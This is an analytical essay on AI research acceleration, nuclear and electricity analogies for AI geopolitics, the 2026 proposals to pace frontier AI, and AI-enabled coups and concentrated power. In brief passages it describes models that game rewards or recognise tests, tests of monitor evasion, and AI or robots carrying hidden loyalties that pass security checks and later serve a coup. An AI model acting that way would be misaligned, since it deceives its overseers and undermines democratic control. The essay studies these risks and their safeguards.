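AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science, because it needs experiments but runs them on computers. It matters more to the estimate than other fields do, because better AI could do the next round of AI research faster. A rapid rise in AI ability through this feedback is called an intelligence explosion.

Whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement depends on the returns to research. If the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement and later gains keep shrinking, progress soon slows. The process sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software that mostly exceed this threshold, and put the chance of an accelerating loop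 at roughly even. They don't expect it to last forever, but they see plenty of room for improvement, since today's language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If 26% of the work took people no time and they did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. That fits the company's August risk report, which described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

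Claude is also getting better at deciding what to try next, which is much harder to automate than writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR looked at seven public measures of progress in algorithms, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish, and found that none had clearly sped up in 2026 by August. Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, so this is weak evidence about what happens inside them. Even inside companies, researchers have to test ideas on chips, and a company with a million AI researchers would still have a limited number to share among them.

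### Does the speed carry over to the laboratory?

Anthropic's economists tried to estimate how much physical work limits each science. *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude, and the company also interviewed 528 scientists. The table takes its results from Radar Digital's summary, *Anthropic* (2026), and adds how long a century of output would take at each speed.

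| Field | Output with today's AI, if everyone used it | Time for a century's output | Output if AI did all the non-physical work | Time for a century's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 51 years | 15–16 times | 6–7 years |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 50 years | 15–16 times | 6–7 years |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 71 years | 3–4 times | 25–33 years |

These results come from a model that keeps the research budget fixed and leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials. Scientists in laboratory fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If AI did everything else, they could do 2.5 times as much physical work. A gain of three or four times is therefore plausible, but ten times is not, unless robots do the physical work. Industry has barely begun to use AI in the lab. In a spring 2026 survey described in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale,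 scientists have to trust them*, 54% of 300 industry leaders saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material.

In drug development, AI can speed up early research, but human trials may still be years away. Inc. Russia describes a project in which Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month for a company that treats food allergies. Early tests found 20 that could pull the molecule behind the allergic reaction off immune cells, and three of those did it better than the standard drug. In another case, a one-man company used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and went from an idea for treating muscular dystrophy to promising results in mice in under 18 months, but trials in people can't start before late 2028.

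Even in the fastest vaccine programme in history, testing took much longer than designing the vaccine itself. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, thanks to years of earlier work on the method, but testing it on people lasted until November. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so AI that picked better candidates could save some testing time by sparing companies many of those trials. But a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for that long.

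Some of the delay comes from institutions, which could choose to move faster. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes much of the slowness of drug development to policy and operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The regulators' rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

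## Will AI change the balance of power between states as nuclear weapons or electricity did?

AI that speeds up research can change which countries are strong. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said of AI that whoever wins it wins, and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Many people who compare AI to nuclear weapons similarly expect the first state with powerful enough AI to have a decisive weapon.

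The political scientist Michael Horowitz, quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, thinks AI has much more in common with electricity or the combustion engine than with a weapon. On this view, the strongest state will be the one that puts AI to use most widely, even if another country invented it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei expected AI to change policy both as nuclear weapons changed geopolitics and as the Industrial Revolution changed economic and social life.

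### How governments tried to control the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace finds that Leo Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best. In September 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". He soon worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release that power. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists discovered fission in 1938, he urged physicists to stop publishing their results, but a team in Paris published anyway.

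In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt separately and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and to seek international control. They refused, and agreed that officials should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already inside the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord uses those leaks to argue against a plan some people have for AI, which is to leave most safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, when the leading team could use its head start to do it. Ord expects that ideas would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, and that rivals would be too close behind to leave much time.

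In March 1946 a committee of American officials and scientists argued in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear programmes, because the same plants could serve peace or war. They therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries would keep only safe activities, such as using isotopes in medicine.

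Three months later the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations. It added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the Baruch Plan failed. Benjamin Boudreaux concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. He argues that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would look just as unfair to its rivals.

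The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly therefore gave the United States less power than one would expect from a decisive weapon. AI could differ if there were an intelligence explosion, because the leader's advantage might then grow instead of disappearing.

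Once each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither could attack without expecting to be destroyed itself, a situation strategists called mutual assured destruction. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country with effective defences might be tempted to strike first.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognised five nuclear powers. Other members promised not to build the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. He doubts that the major powers will agree on AI until they reach a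 similar understanding.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that something like nuclear deterrence already applies to AI. Dan Hendrycks runs a research centre on AI safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Their name for the new form of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and the argument has four steps:

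1. A state that races to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others.
2. Rival states would rather disable such a project than wait for it to finish.
3. They have the means. Insiders or hackers could quietly spoil the training of a model, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Open cyberattacks could hit a data centre's cooling or power supply, and missiles could destroy the building. Putting data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
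4. Every state knows this, so none makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to act to keep this standoff stable. They want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether they comply, so that no foreign official sees the code.

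Hendrycks and colleagues reject two better-known plans. One is a voluntary halt once AI shows dangerous abilities such as hacking. They think it would fail because armies want those abilities and nobody could check that rivals had stopped. The other is an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China has suggested. Satellites would spot the site, and they doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built a way to dominate it. They also fear that a race would make leaders reckless. By their account, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Officials afraid of falling behind in AI might accept a chance of disaster above one in ten.

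The second step of the argument has little historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. States have attacked nuclear programmes, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but mostly when the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so a missile strike on a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war, which makes the threat hard to believe.

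Threats of covert sabotage are easier to believe but much less frightening. A state that launches a nuclear attack can expect to be destroyed in return, whereas sabotage might only delay an AI project by a few months. Iran soon replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke, and an AI developer can keep spare copies of its software. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might well accept that risk.

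It's also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and firms already use it to do part of their AI research. A rival might fail to notice when this became dangerous, or might sabotage a harmless project by mistake. Inspections would reduce both errors, but they would also show the inspectors where to strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If so, we would expect the leading country to avoid alarming the others. In September 2026, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Public remarks reveal little about what intelligence agencies are planning, but Trump did not sound restrained by the threat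 of sabotage.

### Where AI differs from uranium

Most of the methods that limited the spread of nuclear weapons depend on physical facts about uranium and plutonium. AI differs in several ways that matter for control:

- Software copies freely. A country that steals the design of a bomb still has to produce the material for it. Someone who obtains the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model on suitable computers straight away. Makrehchi therefore doubts that traditional treaties would be fast enough.
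- Private firms lead. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to make several competing companies obey it.
- Civilian use is everywhere. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it is a strong warning sign. The data centre that answers customers' questions by day could train a system for attacking power grids by night.
- Governments disagree about the danger. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, whereas AI has had no comparable event.

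Many researchers therefore want to control chips instead of software. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But they emit no radiation, so smuggled chips are harder to detect than smuggled uranium. Chip controls also do little once a finished model has leaked.

Another difficulty is that a rule based only on the number of calculations used in training can miss powerful models. In a 2023 order on AI safety, President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that, and several took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

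### Power through diffusion

If AI is more like electricity, the first country to build the best model may not gain the most from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains from a general-purpose technology come decades after it first appears, from using it across the whole economy. They go to the country with the most people who can install, adapt and repair the technology. In an older theory, a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries and collecting the profits. Ding tests both theories on three industrial revolutions.

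The older theory attributes Britain's rise during the First Industrial Revolution to its cotton industry, while Ding stresses the spread of iron machinery through many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics with the practical skill to put machines to use.

In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, German firms dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economy. American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts to make products such as sewing machines and bicycles, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

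In the third industrial revolution, Japanese firms took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. American firms put computers to use in more parts of the economy, and American universities trained far more people in software.

Three cases can't rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal and iron, and Japan's economy stalled after a financial crash. Still, each case counts against the assumption that whoever leads in the most exciting industry will lead the world. Ding thinks this assumption leads people to overrate China, because China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

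Ding and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that general-purpose technologies change militaries broadly, after a long delay, and partly through the civilian economy. Electricity gave militaries the telegraph, radio, searchlights and submarine batteries, and it ran the factories that made their weapons. Making aluminium for aircraft takes a great deal of electricity, and in the Second World War much of the American supply relied on power from new dams. No single electrical weapon determined which countries were strong, and militaries gained most if their country had a large electrical industry. If AI follows this pattern, it will gradually improve supply, maintenance, intelligence and planning, and countries with a strong civilian AI industry will gain the most.

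The argument from diffusion depends on people doing the work of spreading a technology. If AI agents do much of that work, a country might need fewer engineers to catch up, and access to chips could matter more than schools. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think a nation's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. But they also recommend wide adoption of AI in the economy and the armed forces, so they don't rely on the nuclear comparison alone.

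Both comparisons could turn out to be right. The US Army chose Oak Ridge for its uranium plants partly because the dams of the Tennessee Valley could supply the electricity. Electricity had spread slowly through the economy for sixty years before it helped to produce a weapon that suddenly changed world politics. AI could also spread gradually and still help one state make a breakthrough, such as a way to locate every submarine that carries nuclear missiles. That would threaten the ability to retaliate, on which deterrence depends.

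### Institutions modelled on the past

Both comparisons have inspired proposals for new institutions. The table gives the main ones.

| Model | Proposal for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An agency that sets safety standards and inspects large AI projects | Software is hard to inspect, and the original agency has struggled to enforce its rules |
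| The Acheson–Lilienthal report | An international monopoly over the most dangerous AI work | States and companies would have to give up control of it |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | A joint laboratory where countries develop advanced AI together | CERN publishes its results, but a laboratory making dangerous AI would have to keep secrets |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty | A few states hold the most advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits | Other states may resent a permanent division into two classes |
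| Engineering schools and training for mechanics | Broad technical education, so that many people can put AI to use | It does nothing to stop dangerous uses |

The inspection agency is the best-known of these ideas. Most scholars who discuss it in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* think directly copying the nuclear agency would be a mistake, and many expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about inspection. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early.

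States could also cooperate on safety without agreeing to any limits. Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals and found that simple ideas were easy to pass on. Sharing complex devices required engineers from both countries to work together closely, which risked exposing each side's weapons secrets. Sharing a method for keeping AI under control could cause the same problem if explaining the method revealed how to build a better model.

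Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that safety research can increase the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. They also found that a race between closely matched rivals is especially dangerous.

The Baruch Plan and its predecessors failed, but scholars still find them useful to study. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe point out that between 1944 and 1951 serious people discussed ideas that would normally have looked naive, including that the United States give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. They think a new technology can briefly make governments willing to consider such ideas.

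### The 2026 proposals to limit AI

A similar effort to restrain AI may have begun in 2026, though company leaders have mostly led it. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. That month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. Soviet leaders had a similar suspicion in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed rules for all countries.

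At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a safety accord. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable. It sets rules for how companies check their models but doesn't limit how capable the models may become.

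OpenAI proposed such limits on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue that even a perfectly obedient AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits on how far AI may exceed people would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal doesn't specify a numerical limit or who would enforce it. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

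The suggested yardstick came from an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then:

loss = the average of −ln(p) over many words

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have a lower loss and a lower perplexity.

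Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. It can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with a score that combines their results on many tests:

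| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Negotiators made a similar mistake with nuclear weapons. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of their missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals kept growing.

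Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning in the same way. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more of the first kind of training have also misbehaved less, but this evidence is weakened by newer models being better at recognising a test. Kaplan would combine several measures, including testing the finished model, testing directly whether it can evade monitoring, having outside auditors work inside the company, and waiting before using a new model to develop the next one.

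Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

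An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on advanced chip exports to China. That combination has the weakness Boudreaux found in the Baruch Plan, because the leading country would ask for restraint while protecting its lead. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed only to a channel for handling AI incidents and, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and took nine more years to agree on limits to their missiles.

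## Could AI let a few people hold power without needing everyone else?

AI could also change who holds power inside a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, workers to produce something worth taxing, and officials to collect the taxes. These people can bargain because they can strike, desert, refuse to pay or revolt. English kings who wanted money for wars had to ask Parliament for it, and Parliament asked for concessions in return. If AI could do the fighting, the production and the paperwork, a ruler might no longer have to bargain with anyone.

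This argument depends on the claims that ordinary people gained political power because the powerful needed or feared them, and that AI would remove the need and the fear. History can test the first claim fairly well, but it offers only indirect evidence about the second.

### Why the rich gave up control of the vote

In the 19th century, wealthy European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites did this to prevent revolution. A rich elite could also buy off the poor, but the poor wouldn't believe a promise to keep paying after the danger had passed.

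Suppose a worker earns £50 a year, or £70 in years when the rich share some of their income. After a revolution he could expect £60 a year, because the fighting would destroy much of what the revolutionaries seized. The rich offer to share only in years when a revolt looks likely. If that is seven years in ten, the worker averages £64 and accepts. If it is three years in ten, he averages £56 and revolts. The rich can then prevent the revolution only by giving up control of taxes, which means extending the vote.

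The model explains why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, was slow to become a democracy. German workers were a constant threat, so they could trust the elite to keep paying for a welfare state, and they got that instead of real political power. Full democracy came only after the army's collapse in 1918.

Britain extended the vote in stages. After the Reform Act of 1832, 813,000 people could vote and about 23 million could not. The Act of 1867, passed a year after riots in Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and the Act of 1884 doubled it.

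Some of the evidence for the theory is weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister Earl Grey as wanting reform to prevent revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, points out that they joined remarks from two occasions, and that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, not an uprising. But the theory doesn't depend on this quotation. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested it on European countries from 1820 to 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how much reason an elite had to worry, and found robust support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that the odds of reform are 75% higher after a nearby revolution. The 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany,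 for example, preceded reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands.

Fear doesn't explain everything. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed.

If AI systems could put down any revolt, the worker in the example would gain nothing from a revolution, so the rich would have no reason to pay him or give him a vote. The model can't be used to predict whether people would keep votes they already had, because it assumes that an elite never takes them back. Real elites sometimes do. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them.

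### Armies that needed everyone

People who fight for a state can also ask for something in return. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men, and to many women, in 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studies why states came to need so many soldiers, using figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the averages for years when those powers were at war.

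| Century | Size of army | Share of population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found a clear jump in army size after 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways. They found none after 1789, though many historians credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army because it taught citizens to fight for the nation. Before railways, an army of a million men would have starved, because soldiers mostly ate what they could take from the land around them. After 1859, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms more than doubled. Austria, Russia and several other powers then made conscription universal, so the middle classes could no longer pay to avoid it.

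For about a century, technology made ordinary men essential to war. From about 1970 it made them less so, and armies at war shrank back to roughly their earlier share of the population. Onorato and colleagues attribute this partly to guided missiles, but the evidence for this period is thinner because few great powers have fought wars since then.

The end of the mass army therefore offers a partial test of the worry about AI, and democracy survived and spread. Spain, Portugal and Greece became democracies in the 1970s, followed by South Korea, Taiwan and much of eastern Europe. Military need hadn't guaranteed political rights earlier, either. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, more than a century before Germany became a full democracy. But governments after 1970 still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. AI could remove several kinds of dependence at about the same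 time, and the shrinking of armies is little evidence of what would happen then.

### Living on oil

Some governments already earn most of their money without much help from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. These governments could use oil money to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for strong security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross estimated that oil-rich countries were about 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

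Oil states might have been undemocratic anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo checked this in 2011 by following each country over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil. If anything, they became more democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's harm to democracy appears only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Once governments had taken over the oil industry, oil helped autocrats stay in power. If Ross and Andersen are right, the danger depends on who collects the money. Profits from AI currently go to private companies, and a government would have to tax or seize those profits to become independent of its voters.

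Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this history to AI. States build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, states would get no return from spending on people, and their money would come from AI companies as it now comes from oil wells in oil states. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and its rulers know the oil may run out. They suggest watching tax revenue for signs of this shift. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

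Oil money doesn't always leave citizens poor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea received similar amounts of it per person, a little over $8,000 a year from 1995 to 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's sultan faced a serious threat of revolt and spent money to prevent it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could spot rebels early and fight them with drones.

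Norway has done best of all, with an oil fund of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Canada, Britain and the United States have also produced a lot of oil and remained democracies. The evidence that oil helps dictators survive is much stronger than the evidence that it ruins established democracies, which is encouraging for the countries where most of the leading AI companies are based.

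One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from a country like the Congo in too many ways to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The same reader found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving, while a handful of owners stayed safely in charge of it. Both points are fair, and if AI kept improving, its owners might lose control of it too.

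### Who would refuse an order?

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half failed. Their count doesn't record why, but some well-known coups failed because soldiers or officials refused to go along. When French generals seized Algiers in 1961, President Charles de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio. Many conscripts heard him and stopped obeying the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, special forces did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament.

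Soldiers who refuse to back a coup are often less heroic than they seem. Naunihal Singh, who has studied coups in Ghana and elsewhere, argues that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight one another. A plotter therefore has to convince thousands of people that everyone else already supports the coup.

One soldier's refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese army sent other units. When refusal works, the result isn't always democracy. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar called on soldiers not to shoot protesters. The president fled, and the unit's colonel took power.

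In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. They describe three ways:

- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person.
- The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
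- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power gradually.

The first way would be hard to hide because someone has to buy the robots, and a legislature could refuse to pay for them. The second, a hidden loyalty, would work only if inspectors failed to detect it. The third requires a large lead over everyone else, which an intelligence explosion could produce but ordinary competition probably wouldn't. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the best AI among several institutions, and buying critical government systems from more than one supplier.

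AI could also be trained to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to. But while soldiers each decide for themselves, copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, depending on how the developer had trained it. A developer that decided which orders AI would refuse would also have a kind of veto over an elected government, so Davidson considers when AI should refuse to be one of the hard cases in designing AI.

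### Wealth that keeps its owner's values

Even without a coup, a small group might use AI to hold on to wealth and influence far longer than anyone has before. Large fortunes have usually lost their influence over the centuries. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, gives four reasons:

1. Children don't reliably share their parents' values.
2. Most income goes to workers. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of its income, so the owner's share tends to shrink.
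3. Governments tax large fortunes and redistribute the money.
4. Owners die, and the managers who take over have values of their own.

The Ford Foundation is a good example of the fourth reason. Henry Ford and his son Edsel funded it with profits from their car company. In 1976 Henry Ford II, Edsel's son, resigned from its board, complaining that its work showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. Small changes add up, so if each new set of managers kept 90% of the founder's intentions, about 35% would remain after ten handovers.

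Christiano thinks AI could reverse all four. An owner could choose the values of AI systems, and copies of those systems could manage the fortune indefinitely. Once machines did the work, someone with 1% of the capital would collect about 1% of all income. Taxes are the least certain part. Christiano suggests that machines might win political representation and vote against redistribution, which is a strong assumption. More simply, the owners might have enough power to block the taxes themselves.

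The result could be a kind of lock-in, in which whoever was rich when AI replaced human labour stayed rich. Christiano calls this "plausible though very far from certain". This outcome depends on owners giving AI exactly the values they want and keeping those values unchanged as newer systems replace older ones. If developers can't do that, fortunes might change hands as they always have, or end up serving the AI's goals.

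### How much rulers still need people

Technology doesn't always favour the few. In 1945 George Orwell argued that expensive weapons like tanks and bombers help despots, while cheap, simple ones like rifles give ordinary people a chance. Drones are cheap enough for rebels to buy, and Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* reports that soldiers increasingly regard them as the infantryman's basic weapon and that the US Army is ordering a million. But if one officer could direct thousands of self-guided drones, their price would matter less than the number of people the officer needed to persuade.

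The war in Ukraine shows that armies still need many people. Both sides use drones on an enormous scale but still have hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Ukraine's government also still has to respond to public pressure. In July 2025 it stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence, but parliament restored it nine days later, after street protests and pressure from the European Union.

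President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea in December 2024 also failed partly because people did not follow orders. Yoon sent troops to the National Assembly, but the general in charge of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

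Economic evidence also suggests that rulers still need other people. Workers' share of income has held up so far, so governments still get much of their money from people who work. AI companies also depend on suppliers in several countries. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A would-be ruler couldn't easily take over all of these suppliers. But dependence on foreign suppliers doesn't give a country's own citizens much power. For example, American companies pumped much of Equatorial Guinea's oil, but this did little for people living under its dictator.

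AI companies may already need people less than they did. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The company needed engineers who were hard to replace. Now that AI writes much of the code at some leading companies, a similar protest might have less influence.

Some parts of government may reach this point before others. Stefan Torges, also of Forethought, expects governments to use advanced AI in the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where their work is least visible to legislatures. He warns that as AI replaces soldiers and officials, "there might be nobody left to refuse unlawful orders". That could happen in a few security agencies long before AI replaces most workers, and it would not show up in wages or tax revenue.

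## Could people gradually lose influence over decisions, as they have to large organisations?

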